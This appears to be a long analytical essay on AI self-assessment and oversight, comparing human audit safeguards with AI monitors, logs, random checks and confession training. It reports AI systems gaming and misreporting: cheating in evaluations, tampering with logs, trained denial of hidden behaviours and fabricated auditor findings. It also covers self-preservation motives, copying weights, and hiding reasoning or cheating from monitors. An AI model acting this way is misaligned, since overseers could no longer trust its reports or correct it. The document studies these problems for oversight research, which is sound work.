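Training can make false alarms worse. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an auditor for finding hidden behaviours in other models. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established when the reward was a simple score. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with no hidden behaviours for half of the training. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 72.7 for audit quality, with almost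 no false positives, while the larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

Hall and Thompson had only begun to study whether auditors favour models from their own developer. Their detection rates therefore show how well models can audit agents in general, but not how well a model would audit an agent that runs on the same model.

### Persuading an auditor

The accused agent couldn't reply in these tests, but it could in a simulation by Strange Loop Canon, inspired by corporate audits and the Gujarat experiment. The simulation had 150 cases about purchasing, requests for special access and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. Each decision had some evidence behind it, but not enough to meet the policy. Replies without new evidence persuaded the auditor in about 12% of cases, or 4% when it was reminded to stay independent.

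One model, the actor, submitted its decision and evidence, and a second model, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most versions the actor then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply had added any real evidence. An auditor failed if it objected at first, received no new evidence and then approved the decision, with or without caveats.

In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had met its overall target but done poorly for some small businesses. The auditor spotted the problem at once. The actor conceded that the evidence was incomplete but argued that disclosing the weakness and testing again later would be enough. Such replies sometimes succeeded even though the auditor's first judgment had been sound.

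The reminder failed only in cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses, especially when the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. From that reasoning, the actor learned exactly which objection it had to overcome.

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that replies caused the failures. If the true failure rate without a reply had also been 12%, there would have been about a 4% chance of getting the 25 correct verdicts in that version. The published account doesn't identify the models, so the result may not apply to others. Auditors can also be right to approve a decision without new evidence, because a good argument can show that they misread the evidence they already had. For that reason, the author considered requiring auditors to maintain an objection until they received new evidence or explained why they no longer needed it, but thought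 this might be too strict.

### Models trained to keep a secret

AuditBench tests auditors against models that deny what they do. Anthropic used 14 hidden behaviours to create 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the models not to admit to those behaviours. Before this last step, models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations admitted it on about 9% of prompts, and models that had learned it from invented documents admitted it on about 51%. Afterwards, the rates were about 1% and 2%, so a denial from one of these models is almost worthless as evidence that it lacks the behaviour. According to Rosu and Wang, the auditing systems that developers use largely fail against models trained in this way.

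These models deny their behaviour because researchers trained them to. Strategic concealment would be harder to study, because a model would have to work out for itself that a false report could protect it from correction, and it might be honest whenever honesty had no downside for it. None of these experiments tests a model that conceals its behaviour strategically. The sandbagging transcripts show something fairly similar, but in them a person usually suggested underperforming.

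The results on bias can't show whether a model is concealing something either. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that goes easy on its own work may look as if it is colluding with itself, even if it has no plan to. Moving the work to a fresh conversation effectively remedies that kind of leniency. It might not work on a model deliberately protecting its copies, because such a model could still recognise its own writing, as GPT-4 could in 2024.

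## How AI systems differ from human self-certifiers

A tax authority can fine an evader, and Enron's directors knew what they paid their auditor. An AI model that misreports its work has no money to lose and no fee that others could check for a conflict of interest, so human institutions are a weaker precedent for trusting it. However, developers can rerun a model, examine its internal workings and retrain it, which they could not do with a human accountant.

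### Punishment and training

Human safeguards often work because the assessor has something to lose. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, who keeps the agent honest mainly through incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that all three may fail when the agent is an AI system. Profit shares and fines depend on the agent wanting money, and prison depends on it wanting freedom, but AI agents don't value either by default. Building in these desires could backfire, because an agent that wanted money of its own would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that wanted freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

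The law punishes companies even though they, like AI systems, can't go to prison. But a company consists of people who can lose their jobs, as several did at KPMG. The nearest equivalent for AI is to punish the developer for its model's false reports, which gives the developer a reason to check the model without giving the model a reason to be honest.

A better objection to Kolt is that developers have something stronger than punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists AI counterparts to human sanctions, such as lower training scores, loss of tools and exclusion from a marketplace. It cites a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude to keep prices high. Deducting enough points from programs that charged more than the market average brought the collusion close to zero.

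Penalties in training work by the same arithmetic as penalties for tax evasion. If cheating earns a model one extra point when nobody notices, and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed nine points for cheating to lower the average score, so that training tends to discourage it. A developer can set the penalty that high, whereas a fine can't usefully exceed what an offender owns. But Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties can make agents too cautious to cooperate even when they should, and penalties don't discourage cheating that nobody detects.

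The effect on the cheat is different, though. A taxpayer who pays up for fear of an audit still wants the money, and may start evading if the audits stop. Training changes what the model tends to do, so a successful correction can last when nobody is watching. An unsuccessful one may leave a model that cheats only in the ways the checks miss, because those ways kept earning points. Training penalties also act only on behaviour that has already happened, while a person can be put off by a threat alone. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated less when warned of an auditor, is a partial exception.)

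### Interests that nobody can look up

Lord Cottenham forgot that he owned shares in the canal company, but other people could establish that he did. Nobody can establish a model's interests in this way. It may have none, or training may have given it some that its developer never intended. Courts also ask what would tempt an average judge. They can do this because everyone has some idea of what people want, but the same test can't be applied to models because nobody knows what would tempt an average one.

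Kolt argues that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often do so because they are incompetent, as when an AI customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong. If incompetence were the only problem, an AI assessor would be better placed than Andersen was as Enron's auditor, and the only remaining risk would be that it shares the errors of the system it assesses.

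But Kolt was writing in January 2025, when OpenAI's first agent had only just come into use. Later evidence is harder to explain as incompetence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking exercises in which models had to stay within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules without being prompted to. A set-up mistake made one exercise impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI calls such behaviour cheating but doesn't necessarily mean that the models intended to deceive. A model that has been rewarded for finishing tasks might do the same without any stake in the result, so the tests don't settle whether models have interests.

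### Copies as colleagues

Large firms find it hard to falsify wage reports because any of several hundred employees might reveal the fraud. Copies of a model have no separate careers, friendships or grievances that might lead one of them to speak up. If one copy would keep quiet in a given situation, the others probably would too, so a thousand copies may provide little more protection against false reports than one.

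Copies don't have to behave identically, though, because they can have different instructions and information. Idowu and colleagues propose whistleblower agents that are rewarded for reporting others, which would give them something like an interest of their own. It is unclear whether this new role would override any aims a whistleblower shares with the agents it watches because they have the same weights.

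### What a second reviewer adds

Shared errors are easier to quantify than shared aims. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the faults in some work, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. The share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

The first term is the share of errors that two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the additional share that both miss because they are similar. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the first term is 4% and the second is 16% multiplied by the correlation between their misses.

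| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 120 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for reviewers who miss different shares, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

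A second reviewer that differs more from the first isn't always better, because it may also miss more faults. If both reviewers miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 10.4% of faults go undetected. Replacing the second reviewer with one that misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.1, reduces that only to 10.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the verdicts with a different method. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from each model's own error rate, which choosing another family doesn't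 reduce.

Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason first increased the correlation.

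Human reviewers share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. He calculated this from pooled answers rather than real panels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people are more independent of one another than these models are.

The evidence suggests that newer models differ less from one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers.

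### Overseers without the skill or time

Kolt quotes three law professors on the "basic tautological challenge" of using people to monitor systems that are supposed to outperform people. The amount of material is a problem even for people with the skill to judge it. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigators looking into the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million, so that their AI agents could get through the records.

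Human overseers have coped with similar gaps in expertise. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure waste water without knowing how to run a factory, and checking is often easier than doing. But checking loses this advantage when the overseer has to know the right answer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader scored weaker models too high because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A person grading a more capable model could make the same two mistakes.

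According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced model to monitor another. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous. The monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it watches, and people may rely on the agent more because they believe it is being checked.

### What a model allows that an auditor wouldn't

A tax authority sees one return from each person a year, but a developer can put the same case to a model a thousand times. If the model doesn't misbehave in any of those trials, its rate of misbehaviour in that case is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 incidents in a million uses. The developer can also change one detail at a time to see which ones affect the answer.

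Repeated questioning can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one is consistent, so it passes this check. Repetition also helps little if the model recognises the case as a test, since it may then give the same untypical answer every time.

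People can't review their own work blind, because they remember writing it. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of the work, and using one removed much of GPT-5's bias towards its own patches. The copy may still recognise its own style. A developer could have another model reword the work first, but this might also remove faults that the review should catch.

Reading a model's internal activity can reveal errors that its answers don't. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, but 9.1% when judged by their internal activity. The improvement came from greater accuracy. The errors were at least as correlated as before, so looking inside two similar models doesn't make them independent reviewers.

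A detector may also respond to something other than what its designers intended. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested tools for detecting secret cooperation between AI agents. Published detectors couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. The best new detector could, but it relied mostly on the instruction. Without the instruction, its AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

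A model's written reasoning is much easier to inspect than its internal activity, but it is becoming less informative. AISI tests models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working, are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, and sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. AISI had no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

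OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Since developers are already trying to improve prediction, they may weaken chain-of-thought monitoring without meaning to.

**Training for candour.** Professional bodies can teach accountants ethics, but a developer can directly reward a model for admitting its faults, as OpenAI did with confessions. Without effective training of this kind, a model's self-reports may be of little use. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious in its hacking exercises, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

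The same methods can also train a model to lie. Anthropic trained its AuditBench models to deny their hidden behaviours, with almost complete success. An outsider therefore needs to know how a developer trained a model before relying on its apparent candour.

### Judging a copy, a successor or a rival

Suppose a model has to look for dangerous flaws in a copy of itself, in the successor that will replace it, and in a rival company's model. The legal tests for whether a judge is ruling in their own cause don't settle whether the model is judging itself in any of these cases. The answer may depend on whether the concern is the model's interest in the result or the errors it shares with the model it is checking.

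A model reviewing a copy of itself is the clearest case of shared error, because the two have the same weights. A successor is likely to have many of the same blind spots if the developer reused much of the training. Models from rival developers can also share errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, had a correlation of 0.44. On average, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a rival's model is independent, but developers can measure the overlap by planting known flaws and counting how many both models miss.

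Whether an AI model has a stake in reviewing its own copy depends on what the model wants, if it wants anything. If it wants its own weights to stay in use, it has as much at stake in the copy's review as in its own, because the two share those weights. A model that cares only about its current task has no stake in the copy's result, even though they have the same habits.

A model evaluating its successor could be biased for or against it. A model whose goal was to stay in use would have a reason to fail a good replacement, while one whose goal was to preserve its aims would have a reason to pass a replacement that shared them. A rival model might not be neutral either. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites research that found collusion among agents reviewing one another's work, and notes that such collusion can occur without anyone asking for it.

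Identity also matters for penalties and reputations. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer whose "Model A" has been penalised for misconduct. The developer changes 1% of the model and releases it as "Model A.1", with a clean record. There is no agreed rule for how much a model has to change before it counts as new. Good records raise the same question. If a developer treats its old model's record as evidence about the new one, it can hardly claim that the old model is independent when it reviews the new one.

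It seems right to treat a model that reviews its copy as judging its own cause, because the two almost certainly share errors and nobody can rule out a shared interest. The same presumption should usually apply when a model reviews a successor built by similar methods. A rival's model is more like a colleague from another firm who went to the same school. It isn't judging its own cause in the ordinary sense, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a reviewer without that shared background.

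### Honest error and strategic concealment

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Human precedents are most useful for detecting mistakes. A second instrument would have exposed the fault in Hubble's mirror regardless of anyone's motives, and the same kind of check works on a model that has honestly misjudged its own code. It doesn't matter here that nobody can fine the model, because honest mistakes aren't a response to incentives.

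Strategic concealment differs from honest mistakes because the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being checked. Suppose a model gives false reports in 10% of sessions, and someone checks 100 of 1,000 sessions at random. If the reports are honest mistakes, the checker will find about 10 and correctly estimate a total of 100. If the model is concealing something and recognises 90% of the checks in time to tell the truth, the checker will find about 1 and estimate a total of 10, when the real number is about 91. Drawing the sample after the model has reported, as tax authorities do with returns, prevents this form of concealment.

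Institutions also rely on fear of punishment, colleagues who might talk and concern for reputation to protect against concealment. The differences between people and models weaken these protections most. Outside records are less affected, because a log that the model can't alter can be used to detect lies as well as mistakes.

An overseer may find it hard to tell whether a model misunderstood the rules or is trying to avoid correction. Some of the models in AISI's exercises acknowledged what they had done but said it was allowed, which AISI thought might reflect a misunderstanding. A model that understood the rules and wanted to avoid correction could have given the same answer.

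## Which safeguards carry over to AI systems

The safeguards that make human self-assessment reasonable depend on different conditions, some of which are much easier to arrange for an AI system than others. This difference is missing from both the argument from ordinary practice, which is that people can arrange these conditions for AI systems, and the argument from disaster, which is that AI systems lack them.

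| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does that hold for AI? | Nearest workable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A decider without the same stake or blind spots | Partly, since other models share many errors | A named person decides, with help from an unrelated model |
| No auditing of one's own work | Someone else who can build the tests | Yes, at a cost in time | The assessed model never writes or repairs its own tests |
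| Independent pay and assignment | An assessor who wants money or future work | Yes for evaluators, no for the models they use | A common fund pays, and a public body assigns |
| Delegation by steps | A record that predicts later conduct | Only for the same model on similar tasks | Authority for one type of task, which lapses when the model changes |
| Third-party reporting | Information that the assessor can't alter | Yes, if someone builds the system | Logs on separate machines, and reports from outsiders |
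| Random audits with back-checks | An unforeseeable sample and a competent checker | Yes for common faults that people can recognise | Draw the sample after the model has reported |
| Leniency for confession | Awareness of the fault and some risk of detection | Partly | Reward honesty separately, and check a sample of reports |
| Sanctions | Something to lose | Mostly no for models, yes for developers | Remove what made cheating pay, and penalise the developer |

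### A different decider

When a judge has a stake in a case, another judge takes over. Similarly, another model can take over an assessment from a model that has a stake in it, but this adds little if both models make the same mistakes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the grade for the whole audit. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would therefore get 0 if the auditor ran the developer's own model and relied on that model's account of events. Under the proposal, AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person with the power to withhold the audit opinion must sign it.

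They also calculated how often a second reviewer would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. For the kinds of fault that system handled worst, an outside firm using a model from the same family would find and report 8.9%. An internal team using unrelated models, a rule-based checker and tamper-proof records would find and report 51.6%. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. One is that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have the same cause as the audited model's. A less generous assumption about unrelated models lowers the internal team's figure to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's. If that is roughly right, changing the model matters more than hiring an outsider, although courts worry mostly about a judge's stake in the case.

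Recusal carries over best when a person makes the decision, but that person's signature adds little if they don't understand what they are approving. The FAA approved the 737 MAX although its certification engineers didn't fully understand MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

The ban on auditing one's own work carries over more easily, because it requires only that somebody else build and repair the tests. Engineers or an older model could have debugged the software that tested Claude Opus 4.6, though more slowly. A developer that can't accept the delay can at least rerun a sample of the tests on software the model hasn't changed.

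*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI system audits, found that most auditors were neither external nor independent. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role.

### Paying and choosing the assessor

Rules about auditors' pay work because auditors want money and future business. These rules carry over to the people and firms who assess AI systems, but they don't affect the models those assessors use. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it still relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records.

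*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rules on payment and financial stakes similar to the AI Evaluator Forum's, and suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations. Because the field is small, a long cooling-off period might exclude too many experts. Recent employees of developers could instead work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. Under these rules alone, a developer could still pick a lenient auditor.

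The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, would leave it to developers to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers probably know best when a test will be informative, but Boeing also knew the 737 MAX best, and its decision about which changes to call significant kept the FAA from looking closely at MCAS.

The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a compulsory fee on developers and a public body that assigns evaluators at random and has a second team repeat some of their tests. Public companies already have to fund the PCAOB, which is a precedent for the fee. Random assignment is harder, because few evaluators have the skills and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Still, randomly choosing among three or four qualified evaluators, for a term of several years, would stop a developer from dropping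 one that criticized it.

Some evaluators can survive without developers' goodwill. A commenter from Redwood Research, discussing *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten the organisation's existence. Such an evaluator can speak freely, but it still needs permission to see confidential records.

### Widening authority by steps

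The FAA returned Boeing's certification power in stages, after comparing Boeing's findings with its own. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar approach for AI, in which people could rely fully on AI systems for some tasks while keeping control of others. For instance, if the systems were trustworthy at everything except strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions until later systems were good enough.

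Basing trust on a good record works only if the record predicts later conduct. Boeing's delegates inspected the same kinds of airplane before and after the company regained its full authority. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model within months, and a model that behaves well on small tasks may not behave well on large ones.

A model's description of itself can't fill the gap. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04 when the models were asked directly. The models also tended to understate harmful behaviour. When Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 invented dilemmas, it never chose the shortcut, but it then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks.

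A model's authority should therefore expand one type of task at a time, based on work that someone has checked. A new version's work should be checked again before it gets the same authority. That would be tedious for a developer that releases models every few months, and developers may be most tempted to skip this part of the safeguard.

### Records that the model can't alter

Third-party reporting carries over best. An employer's wage report exposes a false tax return whatever the taxpayer's motives, and a log of the commands an AI system ran can expose a false self-report in the same way.

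The Hugging Face attack shows how this works. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, 2026. Three days later, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity that at first seemed unrelated. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The companies made the connection by matching their records, much as the IRS matches wage records, without relying on an agent to confess.

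Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, including by tampering with logs. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, notes that, according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is encouraging, but successful alterations would also be the hardest to observe.

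Keeping logs on a separate system protects them from the model, but the developer can still change them. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that developers sign each record and deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside witness, so that any later change can be detected. Even a genuine record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored web pages and found that 294 of 298 changed pages had exactly the same length as before. A log of page lengths would have been accurate but would have missed nearly every change. Each record should therefore state what it leaves out.

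Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Existing incident databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning, which may be the only way to learn why an incident happened. This material can also contain users' private data, so a public archive of it would be a bad idea.

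Logs also make some claims easier to check than others. A model that can't hide which tests it ran can still give a false reason why a test failed, just as the firms in Ecuador corrected their reported revenue and then declared extra costs.

### What random checks can find

Random audits need a sample that the model can't foresee, and a checker who recognises a fault on seeing it. Suppose that one self-report in 1,000 hides a fault, and that people fully check $n$ reports drawn at random. If each check catches a share $s$ of the faults that are there, the chance of finding at least one is

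$$1-(1-0.001\,s)^n$$

| Reports checked | If checks catch every fault | If checks catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Checks that catch only half of the faults have to cover twice as many reports to give the same assurance. At an hour each, 3,000 checks would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

Finding a fault is easier than measuring how common it is. If one report in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 3,000 will contain three faulty reports on average but could easily contain one or five. More common faults are much easier to measure. If 2% of reports hide a fault, 3,000 full checks will usually find between 45 and 75, giving an estimated rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. A developer can use that estimate to compare two models or to see whether a correction worked.

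The same sample gives almost no protection against a single irreversible act. With a common fault, each case does limited harm and the average matters, but a single irreversible act can do serious harm on its own. Suppose that one of a million reports conceals that a model has copied its own weights to an outside server. A random sample of 3,000 reports has a 0.3% chance of including that one, and raising the chance to 95% would require checking 950,000. Even then, auditors would discover the copying only after it had happened.

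It is safer to require approval before such acts take effect, as a bank may require a second signature on a large transfer. This safeguard depends on recognising the dangerous steps in advance. Hochberg points out that a harmful plan divided among many agents can consist of actions that each look harmless.

### Rewarding confessions

Barak and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's confession training has an advantage over any outside monitor. While confessing, the model can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. A model is a poor second reviewer of its own answers because the same weights produce both the answer and the review, but those shared weights may help it report accurately on how it reached the answer.

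In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the training cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%, with almost no false alarms. A separate monitor missed 38–46% of the attacks that the self-reports caught. The training was less effective when instructions described the misconduct as routine, and combining self-reports with monitoring was the most robust approach. In the main tests, the researchers told the agents to misbehave, so a model with its own reasons for concealment might be harder to train this way.

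Some models report problems without special training. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on tasks where a test contradicted the instructions. Agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of reports after honest work and 51% after cheating. They omitted it nearly three times as often after cheating (49% against 17%), so reports that mention no problem are good candidates for checking. However, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' disclosure of failures was unstable under reinforcement learning, so developers need to measure it again after each round of training.

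Leniency for self-reporting carries over to AI systems as a way to get leads on faults. But a model's failure to report a fault doesn't show that it has none, because it may not recognise the fault, or may be hiding it and not want to confess even when offered leniency.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Sanctions carry over worst. A developer can penalise cheating in training, but Hochberg argues that this may teach a model to hide it. Suppose a task is impossible, and cheating earns 1 point, or nothing if a monitor detects it. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The effort of cheating subtracts 0.05 points from the model's score, and the effort of hiding it subtracts another 0.05.

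| Action | Average points |
|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.80 |
| Give up | 0 |

Training will then favour concealment. In general, hiding beats open cheating if

$$d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{hidden}} > c$$

where the two $d$ terms are the chances of detection and $c$ is the extra cost of hiding. A fine on top of the lost point would have to exceed 8 points before giving up became the better choice, even if the monitor never flagged honest work. A developer who doesn't know how much concealed cheating the monitor misses can't work out that figure.

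Hochberg prefers to repair the flaw that lets a model gain by cheating, or to reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In this example, the reward would have to be more than 0.8 points. Someone also has to check a sample of the reports, or the model may start calling difficult tasks impossible. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a reward of this kind. The 198 test tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something, because it fears training models to hide misbehavior.

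Some evidence points the other way. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs in which researchers had penalised models for signs of deception in their internal activity. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced models whose programs often passed a visible test but failed hidden ones. With the highest penalty, 13 of 90 did. So penalties can reduce cheating, but nobody has yet shown that Hochberg's conditions describe the training of real language models. A developer can look for concealment with a second monitor that it never uses in training. If the training monitor raises fewer alarms over time but the second one doesn't, the model has probably learned to hide its deception.

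Threats affect some models more than others. In an exploratory part of Ozer and Nti's study, the warning about a human auditor cut cheating by another model, Kimi K3, from 57 of 60 episodes to 26. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, with or without the warning.

Sanctions work more predictably on developers than on AI systems, because developers have money and licences to lose. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make insurance against AI catastrophes possible, since insurers currently have no trusted evidence for pricing it. A careless developer might then pay higher premiums long before any regulator fined it.

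### The two arguments, premise by premise

The first premise of the argument from ordinary practice is that institutions rely on self-assessment every day. They do, but often less than it appears, as when people report wages that their employers have already reported. The next premise, that this reliance is reasonable under certain conditions, holds. In Denmark and Gujarat, the accuracy of reports depended heavily on who else held the information or could check it.

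Records and repeat measurements can contradict a false report whether it comes from a person, a firm or an AI system. Sanctions and whistleblowers do not carry over to AI in this way, because they depend on what people want and on their having different interests. The premise that people can arrange similar conditions for AI is therefore true only for some safeguards. The argument supports using AI self-assessments only where a record or a competent check supports them.

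The argument from disaster exaggerates what institutions learned from their failures. Companies still pay their auditors after Enron, and Boeing again certifies its own finished airplanes. In both cases, legislators or regulators kept the arrangement but changed its rules. The premise about what made self-assessment tolerable is sound, but it combines two conditions: the assessor has something to lose by lying, and other people can hold information that exposes the lie. AI models mostly don't meet the first condition, but the second can be met if someone has built the logs.

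A further conclusion of the argument is that, without those conditions, no self-assessment should settle anything important. That seems right for an irreversible act, but it is too broad for decisions that people can reverse. For those, Vermeule's question about judges applies, and the answer depends on the alternative. For example, a model's unverified report that it has finished sorting a company's invoices might reasonably settle the matter if nobody would otherwise look at them and a mistake would surface within a month.

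### When nobody can check the work

Ghanem and Al-Bander would never let a model's self-report alone decide a verdict. There is a good case for this rule, since a model loses no more by falsely reporting "safe" than by reporting it truthfully, and AuditBench showed that training can make a model deny almost anything. The rule also doesn't require anyone to work out a model's goals.

Redwood Research thinks people will soon have little choice but to rely on AI systems for decisions. It argues that as these systems improve, refusing to rely on them will become uncompetitive and then infeasible, and that much of the most important work, such as making the next generation of AI safe, is very hard to check. Redwood would hand over this work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. It considers a rushed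 handover hugely risky and would much rather have more time.

This position is less opposed to the first than it looks, because Redwood mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with models that behave differently when tested, which self-reports can't settle. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* goes further and argues that giving up control may be right even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. The commenter also distinguishes trusting AI systems not to lie from letting them decide everything, so people could accept a model's reports and still make the decisions themselves.

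Much of the disagreement is about how much work people will still be able to check, and for how long. METR's investigators found that in some cases people already can't read everything. But a person can check a sample of a thousand transcripts, and an ordinary program can verify some results, such as formal mathematical proofs, so that no one has to trust whoever produced them. Neither method works for a research strategy whose success won't be known for years. If most important work becomes like that, people who are told not to rely on the model's word will end up signing opinions they can't evaluate.

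Both sides also need to know whether researchers can detect scheming from anything other than a model's behaviour. If researchers could reliably read a model's aims from its internal activity, they could test Redwood's main assumption, and the sceptics would have evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. Current detectors are far from reliable enough for this.

Finally, the claim that there is no choice depends on competition. A developer that expects a rival to hand over decisions to AI systems next month is under more pressure to do the same than one whose rivals have all agreed to wait. Testing a model cannot show whether such an agreement would hold, because that depends on companies and governments.
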